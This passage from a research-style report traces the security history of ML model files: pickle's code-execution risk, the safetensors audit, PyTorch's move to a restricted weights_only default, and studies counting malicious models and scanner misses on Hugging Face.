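Safetensors files also load faster. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, said in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that they load "around 100x faster on CPU", but did not describe the test.

Leaving out pickle probably explains little of the gain, since PyTorch's archives also store the raw numbers separately from the pickle. The main advantage is that a program can use the numbers directly from the file on disk without first copying them into memory. It can also read just the tensor it needs, or part of one, because the header gives the position. This helps people who split a large model across several graphics cards, as each card's process can read only its own share.

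### The 2023 audit

Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face wanted outside experts to check it. Trail of Bits reviewed it with a team that included Sultanik and Hussain, who had presented Fickling two years earlier.

It isn't clear who paid for the safetensors audit. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) says that EleutherAI engaged Trail of Bits, and Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) also names EleutherAI as the client. EleutherAI's own announcement says Hugging Face ordered the audit, in close collaboration with EleutherAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

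Two consultants examined the safetensors code from 20 to 24 March 2023. They reported ten problems: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one whose severity they could not determine. According to EleutherAI, the audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

The most notable problem was that the library did not check whether the file ended where the header said it should. An attacker could append other data to make a file valid in two formats, which two programs would read as different models. Hugging Face fixed this. The auditors also criticized the use of JSON, because programs disagree on things such as how to handle a repeated name, and recommended a custom binary header instead. Trail of Bits had itself suggested JSON as a replacement for pickle in 2021. Hugging Face kept the JSON header, which it now limits to 100 megabytes.

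The problem of undetermined severity was that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors was vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. A program normally has to load a pickle to convert it, so someone trying to get rid of a malicious pickle could trigger its payload.

In the announcement, EleutherAI called safetensors "safe and ready to become the default", while the audit by Dahlgren and colleagues described "significant flaws" and rated the library's handling of data as weak. Both descriptions are fair, because the flaws could make a program crash or misread a model but are much less dangerous than a format that runs code by design. A week of auditing can't rule out further bugs, though the developers wrote the library in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

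### Did people switch for speed or for safety?

Hugging Face has always advertised safetensors as both safe and fast. When the PyTorch Foundation received the format from Hugging Face in April 2026, it likewise praised safetensors for preventing code execution and for "significant speed across complex computing architectures" (PyTorch Foundation, 2026).

Speed probably mattered a great deal. EleutherAI noted that the danger of pickle was well known in computer security but not in machine learning more broadly. People who had never heard of the danger had no reason to switch for safety, but they would notice if a large model loaded faster. Users of AUTOMATIC1111's program, one of the projects listed in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, are the clearest exception because they already worried about malicious pickles.

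In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024, and read developers' discussions of the format. They attributed the growing interest in safetensors to both security and efficiency. Developers also complained of errors when loading models and of models that performed worse after conversion.

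The same study suggests that many owners did not make the choice themselves. Many of the switches came about through a Hugging Face tool that converts a PyTorch model and proposes adding the new file to the repository. Anyone can use the tool on any public model, so owners often received proposals from strangers, and most ignored them. The researchers collected more than 43,000 proposals.

Default settings were also a major reason safetensors spread. At first, Transformers chose safetensors files where they existed, but only if users had installed safetensors. Hugging Face then made safetensors part of the normal installation and planned to make it the default for saving models a few months after the audit. After that, people would publish safer files without having to think about speed or security. Speed probably helped most by making this change easier to accept. When NumPy's developers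 made loading safer, the only other thing users got was an error message, while Hugging Face could also offer faster loading.

### Why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

In 2024 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used a pickle file to run code inside Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face responded that it could ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or look for a way to allow them while reducing the risk. It chose the third option "for now".

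Hugging Face's main argument against banning pickle was that people found it familiar and easy and still used it frequently, often for tests or other low-risk work. A ban would have disrupted that work. As a middle course, the company offered documentation, scanning, warning labels and support for safetensors. Hugging Face also had to isolate the parts of its own systems that load models, and described the whole effort as a burden on its engineers. It did not rule out ending support for pickle, and passed on a warning from Patry that this might happen "in the near future". More than two years later, people are still uploading pickles to the hub.

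Besides these three choices, Hugging Face could have blocked only the files that its scanner marked as unsafe. But all 21 "unsafe" files in Qin and colleagues' sample were false alarms, so blocking them would not have improved security. A more promising choice would have been to require safer formats for new uploads and leave old models alone. Researchers could still have used pickle privately, and the hub would have stopped accumulating files that it would have to scan forever. But some libraries, like SetFit, had no other format ready.

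The company also complained that other open-source projects and large technology and security firms had been "largely silent on contributing to solutions". As a result, it wrote, Hugging Face had to decide on a philosophy and pay for the defenses by itself. This was somewhat unfair, since in the same post Hugging Face credits Microsoft with helping to build picklescan, and EleutherAI and Stability AI with helping to arrange the audit. PyTorch had also offered the restricted `weights_only` mode since November 2022. But users had to turn that mode on themselves, and a website's scanner could not make up for a loading function that ran whatever code a file contained. Hugging Face asked its users to press the developers of their favorite libraries for safer defaults.

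Two years later, Hugging Face described the history more gently. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) called the danger of pickle "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" that would become unacceptable as people shared more models. The company hosted the files and was judging in hindsight, but its actions fit this account reasonably well. It introduced a scanner and a new format within weeks of each other in 2022, when model sharing was growing quickly.

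### How much pickle remains

The earliest large count is in Fetterman's (2023) *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, an article for the software company Splunk. In late March 2023, he found 218,886 PyTorch files and 29,289 other pickles on Hugging Face, and calculated that the two groups made up 83.5% of all model files. This share is too high because his search left out safetensors files, which had existed for six months. Still, a ban on pickles at the time would have affected 89,354 repositories by 19,459 authors.

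Fetterman also estimated that fewer than 1% of files were risky. He based this on 39 risky imports in a sample of just over 800 files. If each import came from a different file, nearly 5% of the files would be risky. The lower figure is possible only if a few files contained most of those imports.

Kellas and colleagues measured downloads instead. Repositories containing pickles had more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which Transformers would normally choose, so the total doesn't show how many pickles people loaded. The other 400 million or more were from repositories that had only pickles, which left users no safer file to choose. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles.

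Monthly downloads were still rising two and a half years after safetensors became available. Owners often keep the pickle file after adding a safer copy so that older programs continue to work.

Pickle is rarer among new models, but Qin and colleagues' 2026 sample still included 9,544 pickled models, some from Nvidia and IBM. The most popular was in an OpenAI repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

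By then safetensors had become the hub's default format. Georges, who wrote the scanning page in 2022, is now one of the format's two main maintainers. The two maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may be able to save models in the safetensors format.

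## PyTorch's change of default, 2021 to 2026

PyTorch's users first asked for safer loading five years before Hugging Face announced this work. In February 2021 they opened two requests in the project's issue tracker, 52181 and 52596. Issue 52181 was a request for a safe way to load only a model's weights, and for `torch.load` to work this way by default. The Register's article on Fickling mentioned a developer's recent complaint about pickle, which was probably one of these two requests.

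A few weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had recommended a new way of saving models. The change requested in issue 52181 was easier for users, because a stricter `torch.load` could still read the weights in their existing files. PyTorch's developers took nearly four years to make the change.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Users ask for safe loading by default | |
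| October 2022 | Developers add the `weights_only` setting, switched off | 20 months |
| July 2024 | Version 2.4 begins to warn users | 21 months |
| January 2025 | Version 2.6 switches the setting on | 6 months |

### A warning, then an option

The first response was a change to the documentation. In June 2021 Meghan Lele's *Add pickle security warning to package docs* put a warning about pickle on the page for torch.package, a PyTorch tool for bundling a model with its code. The warning could help only people who read about that tool. It replaced a notice that the tool was not yet public, which would stop being true with version 1.9. PyTorch's maintainers had told Trail of Bits in January that they would consider more warnings, but Lele didn't mention that exchange when describing the change.

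In October 2022 PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` option to `torch.load`. A programmer who wrote `torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)` could load only tensors and a few simple types, such as numbers, text and lists. If the file required anything else, loading it would produce an error. In *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the developers called pickle's ability to run code a "security issue" and wrote that the change addressed issue 52596 "to some extent".

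That description was fair because the setting did nothing until somebody turned it on, and people who knew to turn it on probably already knew about the danger. A company could at least turn it on for all its programs at once with an environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on).

### How the restricted pickle machine works

AUTOMATIC1111's check, which appeared the same autumn, kept Python's pickle machine and replaced its import method. PyTorch's developers instead wrote their own pickle machine, starting from Python's code. The table compares the two machines, using *_weights_only_unpickler.py* from PyTorch 1.13.1.

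| Instruction | Python's machine | PyTorch's restricted machine |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any module and finds the named item in it | Looks up the name in a fixed table, and stops if it isn't there |
| REDUCE | Calls any function | Calls only functions and classes from the table |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an object of any class | Creates only a Parameter, a tensor that training adjusts |
| BUILD | Restores the contents of any object | Restores only tensors, Parameters and ordered dictionaries |
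| STACK_GLOBAL, INST, OBJ | Imports or calls what the file names | Stops, because it has no code for these instructions |

The main protection is in the GLOBAL instruction. The table pairs each permitted name with something PyTorch has already loaded, so the machine never imports anything. If an attacker adds the greeting from the first example to a model's data.pkl, the restricted machine reads the name `exec`, doesn't find it in the table and stops at the first instruction, before the text of the print command reaches the stack.

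Leaving out STACK_GLOBAL costs ordinary users little, because PyTorch by default writes an older version of pickle that doesn't have this instruction.

But the first version was too strict to be a default. Its description lists decimal numbers among the permitted types, while the code in version 1.13.1 has no branch for BINFLOAT, the opcode that pickle uses to store them. A plain state dict would still load, since its weights are in the archive's raw data. However, a checkpoint for resuming training usually also records settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001, and the first version would have rejected it. The table of permitted names was also part of PyTorch's code, with no function for adding to it, so a user whose file contained another type could only turn the restriction off.

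### Twenty-one months without a warning

Mikayla Gawarecki, a PyTorch developer, summarized requests to PyTorch about creating and loading models in *State of model creation/initialization/seralization in PyTorch Core*. The summary is undated, but it cites issue 97196, so it is later than the change that added `weights_only`, number 86812.

Gawarecki mainly criticized `torch.load` for having to read the whole state dict into memory. A program that created a model and then loaded its weights could need memory for two sets of weights, one random and one from the file. Users had asked to load a single tensor at a time, or to leave the data on disk until the program needed it. Gawarecki planned three improvements, all to do with memory or with how programs create a model, and did not mention pickle's dangers in the summary.

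Issues 52181 and 52596 would have belonged on a list of users' requests about loading, so their omission suggests that they were not a priority, though other developers may have been working on security. Safetensors already offered the features that these users wanted, so PyTorch's slow progress on memory use also gave people a reason to move to the safer format.

PyTorch 2.4, released in July 2024, began to print a warning when a program called `torch.load` without specifying whether to use the restricted mode. *Add explicit parameters for torch.load*, a change to the training library DeepSpeed, quotes the warning. The warning mentions the danger of malicious pickles, states that the default will change in a future release, and recommends the restricted mode for any file the user doesn't fully control. By then, users could also approve more types for this mode.

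The warning appeared when people loaded a model, so they no longer had to look up pickle to learn about the danger. But a library's developers could silence it by setting `weights_only` to either `True` or `False` in their code. If they chose `False`, the coming change of default would not affect the library. DeepSpeed's developers responded to the warning by adding explicit settings to their calls.

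### What the new default rejects

The developers made the switch in PyTorch's nightly test builds in the autumn of 2024, and it reached ordinary users with version 2.6 in January 2025. Gawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, cited an incident in which a ByteDance intern attacked training runs through model checkpoints, and expected the new default to improve safety "incrementally". The announcement told users what would happen to their files:

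- State dicts of ordinary tensors should load as before.
- Whole models saved as Python objects will fail, and users have to set `weights_only=False` to load them.
- Files with NumPy arrays, custom kinds of tensor or other objects will fail until the user approves the functions and classes they need.

Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of popular repositories with only pickles had at least one model that the restricted mode rejects. This is the best measure of the disruption to downloaded models. They did not measure the checkpoints that researchers keep for themselves, which probably fail more often because people save more than weights in them.

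When `torch.load` rejects a file, the error message gives users two ways to continue. They can set `weights_only=False`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code, so the instructions are to do this only with a file from a trusted source. They can also keep the restriction and approve the function or class that caused the error, if they trust it.

Changing the setting takes one word, while approving types can take several attempts. PyTorch provides a function that lists the unapproved names in a file, but it reads the pickle without running it, so it can miss types that are created only during loading, such as NumPy's number types. With a NumPy version older than 1.25, a user can approve everything on the list and then get another error about `numpy.dtype[float32]`. With a newer version, the user has to approve `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType` instead. Few people who only want to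 load their model will know whether either class is safe.

A file can call any function the user has approved, and can create objects of any approved class and set their contents.

Even some of PyTorch's own components did not work properly with the restricted mode. One was SWALR, which adjusts the learning rate during training. PyTorch corrected how SWALR saves and loads its state in version 2.10, a year after the default changed, according to the release notes.

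Turning the restriction off carries little risk when users load checkpoints they made themselves. The risk is greater when the same line of code later loads a stranger's model, or when a library's developers turn the restriction off for all their users, as flair's did. If a library supports both old and new versions of PyTorch and leaves the setting out, the same call restricts loading for users of new versions but not for users of old ones.

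Administrators who can't edit the code can use two environment variables. The first, added in 2022, turns the restriction on everywhere, even where a program explicitly turns it off. The second turns the restriction off, but only for calls that don't specify a setting, so it can't override a developer's decision to use the restricted mode.

### Two flaws in the restricted mode

On 18 April 2025 GitHub's security advisory *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a file run code even with `weights_only=True`. The person who reported it told GitHub that people used this setting to protect themselves because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. The flaw therefore mattered most to users who had taken the warnings seriously.

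The cause seems to have been a way around the restricted pickle machine. PyTorch can save models in a format called TorchScript, and `torch.load` passed those files to a different loader even when the restriction was on. Version 2.6 had fixed the flaw before the advisory appeared, but people using older versions remained exposed.

One of them, still using version 2.1.2, asked for help on PyTorch's developer forum in May 2025. *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2* describes copying ten changes from version 2.6 into the old code and getting a series of errors. Someone replied that repairing such an old version probably made no sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!" This answer fits poorly with the warning in version 2.4, which recommended the restricted mode for files that a user does not control.

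The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was the memory bug mentioned in the first section. Ji'an Zhou found it, according to GitHub. The restricted machine had failed to check two things:

- SETITEM, an instruction for adding an entry to a dictionary, also worked on objects that were not dictionaries.
- A file could declare a different amount of tensor data from the amount in the archive.

The problem with SETITEM was already present in version 1.13.1. The machine checks that APPEND adds items only to a list, but a few lines later it lets SETITEM change whatever is on top of the stack. The mistake remained for more than three years in a 288-line file whose only purpose was security.

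PyTorch released version 2.10, which contains the fix, on 21 January 2026, six days before the date on GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). PyTorch's release notes list one of the changes that GitLab cites, the correction to SWALR, among the ordinary bug fixes for optimizers, so a user reading that entry would see no reason to update for security.

By then the developers had become more careful about what they promised. In October 2025 Gawarecki added a description of the limits of `weights_only` to PyTorch's documentation. The setting doesn't stop a file from exhausting the computer's resources, and it may not prevent memory corruption. A file can also load normally and cause damage later. For example, it can list positions that lie outside a tensor, and the user's own program may then write to the wrong part of memory.

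The restricted mode is still useful despite these two flaws. Under the old default, an attacker only had to name `exec`, while each of these attacks depended on a mistake that the developers could correct.

### Safetensors in PyTorch

A restricted pickle machine still has to follow instructions from an untrusted file, while a safetensors file contains no instructions. PyTorch first added safetensors support to Distributed Checkpointing, its system for saving models spread over many machines, in version 2.8. Version 2.13, from July 2026, lets users load safetensors files with the familiar `torch.load` function, according to PyTorch's release notes.

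`torch.save` still uses pickle by default, according to PyTorch's May 2026 documentation, so anyone who follows PyTorch's basic instructions for saving a model produces a pickle file. In April 2026, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face told the PyTorch Foundation that moving the safetensors format there was a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". PyTorch's developers have not set a date for this change.

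PyTorch's developers are also extending the restricted mode to other uses of pickle. Computers that train a model together send Python objects to each other. Since version 2.14, released in September 2026, programs can apply `weights_only=True` to these objects. The developers present this as a way to improve the security of training clusters.

### An avoidable delay or a normal one

PyTorch's delay is easiest to justify for the period after October 2022. If the developers had made the first version of the restricted loader the default, many people could not have resumed their own training runs, because it rejected decimal numbers. Users had no way to approve further types, so they would have learned to write `weights_only=False` everywhere, and a later, better version would not have affected that code. NumPy's developers changed their default within months, but their ordinary files did not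 contain a pickle. PyTorch's developers needed time to build the list of approved types and useful error messages, and six months of warnings before the switch was reasonable notice.

Compatibility doesn't explain the 20 months before that, since an optional setting doesn't break anyone's files. The work was not especially hard either. The restricted machine was short and based on existing code, and at about the same time an anonymous hobbyist wrote a script that gave AUTOMATIC1111's users a simpler check.

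The 21-month gap between the option and the first warning is also hard to justify fully, because a warning would not have stopped any file from loading. The developers could argue that people ignore a warning that appears with every harmless model, as Fickling's users had reason to do, and that in 2022 they had little to offer anyone whose files the restricted mode rejected. That is a good reason to have waited until users could approve their own types, but the functions for doing so should not alone have taken nearly two years.

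A faster schedule seems realistic. The developers could have added the option within six months of the request, spent a year improving it, and then warned users for six months. The safer default would then have arrived in early 2023, about two years sooner than it did. Some files would still have failed to load, as they did in 2025, but people would have had two fewer years to write code that depended on the old default.

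## Malicious models found on public hubs

PyTorch's delay in changing its default did more harm if attackers were already hiding payloads in model files. Researchers have found more than two hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, but other researchers seem to have made most of them. The published reports name no victims.

### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024 JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained real, harmful payloads. The company scanned new uploads several times a day. PyTorch models were the largest group, followed by Keras models.

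One of the PyTorch models, goober2, came from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a remote shell, which let someone on another computer run commands on the victim's. The payload had separate code for Windows and for other systems. A harmless demonstration doesn't need this. To show that loading a model can run code, other people had simply made one open the Mac calculator.

There were still signs that a researcher had made the model. Its shell connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After someone deleted the model, JFrog found copies from a user called star23 that connected to other addresses, and the page for one of them carried a warning not to download it. JFrog concluded that the models might have come from researchers or AI practitioners, but pointed out that researchers are not supposed to publish working exploits.

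JFrog also set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection closed after a day.

Users had reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users were victims, but it describes no damage, and the users could also have noticed the payload without running it.

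It is unclear how many of the 100 models were attacks. JFrog writes that it counted only harmful payloads, but it also writes that most "malicious" payloads on the hub were attempts by researchers or people seeking a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. JFrog's own researchers had uploaded a model, under the name MustEr, that got past Hugging Face's scanner, so any count of malicious models will include some made by security researchers.

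### Malicious pickles before 2024

The three malicious pickles that HiddenLayer described in December 2022 were better evidence of criminal intent. They had appeared in January, July and November of that year and were built to install parts of Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit, security testing tools that criminals also use. Other malware had used the same internet addresses, so HiddenLayer thought the pickles probably did not come from research or an authorized test. But it did not name the repositories where people had uploaded them.

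Making such files was also getting easier. In August 2022 Mythic gained a module that puts its remote-control program into a pickled model.

HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023) describes three more PyTorch models that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. Two, from November 2022, opened a remote shell. One connected only to the victim's own computer and the other to an address on a private network, so an outsider could not have used them directly. A payload hidden in the weights of the third, from February 2023, displayed a message telling the user to check files properly next time. Someone submitted that model about half an hour after creating the payload, probably to see whether antivirus programs would detect it. No antivirus program flagged any of the three models.

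In the spring of 2023, Fetterman still saw "no strong evidence of malicious exploitation" of shared models. That August, a security tester, 5stars217 (2023), described uploading malicious models to Hugging Face through accounts named after companies that weren't yet on the site. The tester chose the names to make the models look credible, but engineers from those companies soon began asking to join the accounts. They had mistaken the accounts for their employers' own, so Python's advice to load only trusted data would not have helped them.

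### Two searches of the hub in 2024

Zhao, Hou and colleagues carried out the largest search of that period, described in *Models Are Codes* (2024). They worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that kept a copy of Hugging Face on its own servers, and examined 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets over three months. They used Fickling to turn suspicious pickles into readable code, then traced how data moved through it. A model was suspect if, for example, its code read a user's private data and passed it to a function that sends data over the internet. The researchers reviewed the results by hand.

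Of the 91 malicious models found, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The total includes harmless proofs of concept, which only show that an attack is possible.

Zhao and colleagues also found nine datasets with malicious loading scripts. One script stole passwords and cookies from Chrome, and another sent details of the victim's system to a server. These were clearer attempts at theft than the remote shells. A safer model format would not have stopped them, because loading scripts are ordinary Python code.

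Ten of the malicious models came from star23. Their shells connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that an attacker was hiding behind intermediate servers. But the models were labeled for research use, and nobody had sent commands to JFrog's decoy. A careless test would explain these connections at least as well. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a model from MustEr, the account JFrog had used for its own test.

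Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment instead of only reading their code. They recorded every call to Python and the operating system, and found possible signs of malicious behavior, such as opening a network connection or starting a new program, in 86 files. After reading the records, they judged 14 of these malicious. The other 72 had only opened a connection from the computer to itself.

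Five of the 14 seem to have been tests. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed "pwnd!". The other nine all used the same code to open a remote shell. That code is nearly identical to code that Zhao and colleagues reproduce from one of star23's models, so the same person may have made many of the most serious files in both studies. Adding up the published counts would therefore count some models twice.

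### Whether the scanner or the malware came first

Hugging Face was very probably scanning pickle files by 6 September 2022. The oldest malicious items that Zhao and colleagues found on the hub date from March 2022, so the first malicious upload seems to have come before the scanner.

This order may not hold for real attacks, because the March date covers dataset scripts as well as models and may be that of a harmless proof of concept. HiddenLayer's earliest pickle, from January 2022, is more likely to have been a real attack, but it may not have been on Hugging Face.

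The public reports of malicious models all came after Hugging Face introduced its scanner. HiddenLayer published its findings in December 2022, and reports of larger numbers followed in 2024. As far as the published record shows, Hugging Face acted on warnings and demonstrations, before any confirmed attack on its users. NumPy's developers had done the same in 2019.

### Two models the scanner missed

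In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that opened a remote shell. The hub's scanner had not marked either as unsafe because it could not read the files properly.

ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method. They did not imitate a popular model or use a misspelled version of a well-known name. PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them, so a victim would have had to do extra work to load them. One of the models was called ballr7, which suggests that its creator was connected with baller423 or copying the name. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

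### Files that downloaded more malware

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, an article last updated in July 2026, describes several PyTorch files from one suspicious account. Loading these files downloaded and started a program that gave an attacker control of the computer. The program was made with VShell, a tool for security testers that suspected Chinese state hackers have also used. It connected to its server through a service of the internet company Cloudflare, which hid the server's location.

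This looks more like a real attack than the models ReversingLabs found, because someone took steps to hide who controlled the program. But Rapid7 names no victims, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Two of the files were only 495 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. Anyone looking for a working model would probably have noticed, so the attacker may have planned to get the files loaded in some other way. The account also stored a copy of the remote-control program, which suggests the attacker was using Hugging Face partly as free storage.

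### The ByteDance case

When PyTorch's Mikayla Gawarecki announced the safer default, she cited a 2024 case that did not involve a public hub. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models.

ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to Insurance Journal (2024). TechNode (2024) reported that ByteDance also demanded a public apology and claimed that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. According to the same report, the company said the tampering disrupted a research project but not its official projects or other business.

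The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reported that an appeal was still undecided in October 2026.

The two sides disagree about how much he did. Tian says that he stopped or froze one colleague's training jobs about five times in ten days, because that colleague had been stopping other people's jobs. He rejects the word "poisoning". Five former colleagues, writing under their own names, allege that the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects. According to Huxiu, they accuse him of:

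- adding random noise to the weights of a shared model that the training depended on
- changing the training code so that the model got worse instead of better
- leaving a backdoor on a shared drive through which he could send commands

These are one side's claims, and Huxiu noted in mid-October 2026 that Tian had not publicly answered them.

The allegation about noisy weights most closely resembles the checkpoint attack Gawarecki described, but neither PyTorch's restricted mode nor safetensors protects against altered weights. A restricted loader could have stopped a payload in a shared checkpoint, but someone who could also change the training code had other ways to do damage. The case gives companies a good reason to control who can change shared files, but it is weak evidence that strangers' models are dangerous.

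### The count in 2026

Ali and Case (2026) describe the newest search in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. They tested 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, plus 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They loaded and ran each model in a separate process and recorded what it made the operating system do. They found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and none on the other two hubs.

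Most of the repositories' names show what the models were for, with 31 of the 41 containing "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). One account had uploaded nine of these models.

Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was posted as a version of Qwen, a Chinese language model. Its weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a remote shell. It had been on the hub for three days without a warning and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it. The account name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests that even this model may have been a test. Hugging Face removed it within two days.

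The other, called test-lora-weights, read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it and other system details to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged this one, and nobody had downloaded it. It was still on the hub in September.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims these models had, because researchers and automated scanners also download models. The most downloaded of the 41 models, with 192 downloads, had "scanner-bypass-poc" in its name, so people looking for a useful model are unlikely to have chosen it. Of the 41, 35 had no downloads when Ali and Case found them.

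Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering another 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones. They classify two of these as real-world malware. One, disguised as a small language model, had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Automated programs probably made many of these downloads, since so many people are unlikely to have found an unknown account's model that quickly. The other model searched the victim's past commands for passwords and opened a remote shell. Hugging Face disabled access to it after Ali and Case reported it.

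Some of these attacks would probably fail on a computer with up-to-date software. Ali and Case ran PyTorch models using PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.4, which are both older than the safer default in version 2.6.

The table compares the three searches. For 2026 it gives only the first period.

| Search | Examined on Hugging Face | Malicious | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 | 7,800 |
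| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 model files | 14 | 930 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 2,600 |

The last column doesn't show whether the danger is growing. Zhao and colleagues included 133,058 repositories with no model in them, which makes malicious models look rarer. Nine copies of one payload make up most of what Casey and colleagues found. Ali and Case looked only at new uploads, and may have caught test files that their owners would later have deleted.

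The 2026 count is also too low. In a subset of 10,000 models, other scanners and a manual check found eight malicious ones. Ali and Case's system had caught five of them.

### Why denylists miss files

Hugging Face's picklescan relies on a denylist, and Trail of Bits had pointed out that a complete denylist would have to cover nearly every Python library. Attackers can also download the free scanners and test a file before uploading it.

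Adding more functions to the list causes false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models. Hugging Face labeled all of them unsafe, but none turned out to be malicious. In the subset of 10,000 models from 2026, the scanners together flagged 565, of which 557 were false alarms.

Even a complete list of forbidden functions would not be enough, because the scanner also has to read each file the same way as the program that loads it. If the scanner doesn't support a format or stops at an error, it may never reach the forbidden function. The scanner missed the two models ReversingLabs found for this reason. Hugging Face fixed that problem in early 2025, but in December *The Hacker News* ran the headline "Picklescan bugs allow malicious PyTorch models to evade scans and execute code" (cited in Nguyen et al.).

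Ali and Case tested four scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, found 12, picklescan found 23, Fickling 33 and ModelAudit 38. Hugging Face had flagged only six, plus some of the files in a seventh. The test was unusually hard because many of the models were made to get past scanners. It shows what a determined attacker can do, but not how often a scanner would miss an ordinary payload.

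Casey and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in formats they considered unsafe. Most of these files were harmless, and many were in formats the scanner did not cover, such as NumPy's and ONNX. The 38% therefore measures how much of the hub the scanner covered, not how much malware it caught.

The alternatives to a denylist also have drawbacks. Ali and Case tested several on a collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had published. PickleBall, the allowlist system that Kellas and colleagues designed, blocked all the malicious models but also rejected 51 of the harmless ones.

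Ali and Case's own system, which runs the models, raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious models. In 23 of these, the payload ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those payloads only printed text. The system took about 12 seconds for a typical model, while picklescan needed less than a tenth of a second.

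## Explanations for the delay, compared across the cases

Between 2001 and 2022, people asked for safer handling of pickles at least seven times. Some requests got a response within weeks, but PyTorch's users waited nearly four years for a safer default.

| Year | Who warned | Whom they addressed | What they asked for | Who could act | What changed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Paul Rubin | Python's developers | Code that could load strangers' pickles safely | Python's developers | New wording in the manual the next month, but no safe loader |
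| 2011 | Slaviero | Security testers and programmers | No pickles between parties who don't fully trust each other | The developers of each program | Red Hat fixed one tool before the talk; no general change |
| 2019 | A NumPy user | NumPy's developers | A `numpy.load` that doesn't run code | NumPy's developers | Pickles off by default after three months |
| 2020 | Whoever reported CVE-2020-13092 | scikit-learn's developers and users | A fix for `joblib.load` | The developers of scikit-learn and joblib | No safer default; Hugging Face offered a separate format, Skops, in 2022 |
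| 2021 | Trail of Bits and PyTorch's users | PyTorch's developers | A new format, or safe loading by default | PyTorch's developers | An option after 20 months, a safer default after nearly four years |
| 2021–22 | Trail of Bits, Kilcher and others | People who share and load models | Caution with strangers' files | Hugging Face | A scanner and safetensors by September 2022, 18 months after the Fickling article |
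| 2022 | Stable Diffusion users | One another | A check before loading | AUTOMATIC1111 | A check that was on by default, about three months after the model's release |

These times depend on where the count starts. Harris (2019) announced NumPy's new default in *NumPy 1.16.3 release* on 21 April 2019, 95 days after a user opened issue 12759. But NumPy had offered `allow_pickle` as an option since 2015, about three and a half years before it changed the default. PyTorch moved from the option to the safer default faster than NumPy did. According to the newsletter Weekly Project News, PyTorch took 27 months, from October 2022 to the release of version 2.6 on 29 January 2025.

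The cases also influenced one another. Trail of Bits wrote the 2021 warning and later audited safetensors. Hugging Face asked readers of its page on pickle scanning to join the discussion of PyTorch's issue 52181. Safetensors may then have reduced some of the pressure on PyTorch by giving PyTorch users another way to share weights.

One exception is enough to show that an obstacle doesn't prevent a change by itself. Showing how much an obstacle contributed to a delay is much harder with so few cases, so any ranking of the causes is partly a matter of judgment.

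### The danger was already in the manual

Maintainers had a reasonable argument for not changing pickle. Its manual already included a warning about untrusted data, and only the user knows where a file came from. If maintainers treated every dangerous use as a bug, they would have to remove a feature that many people use only on their own files.

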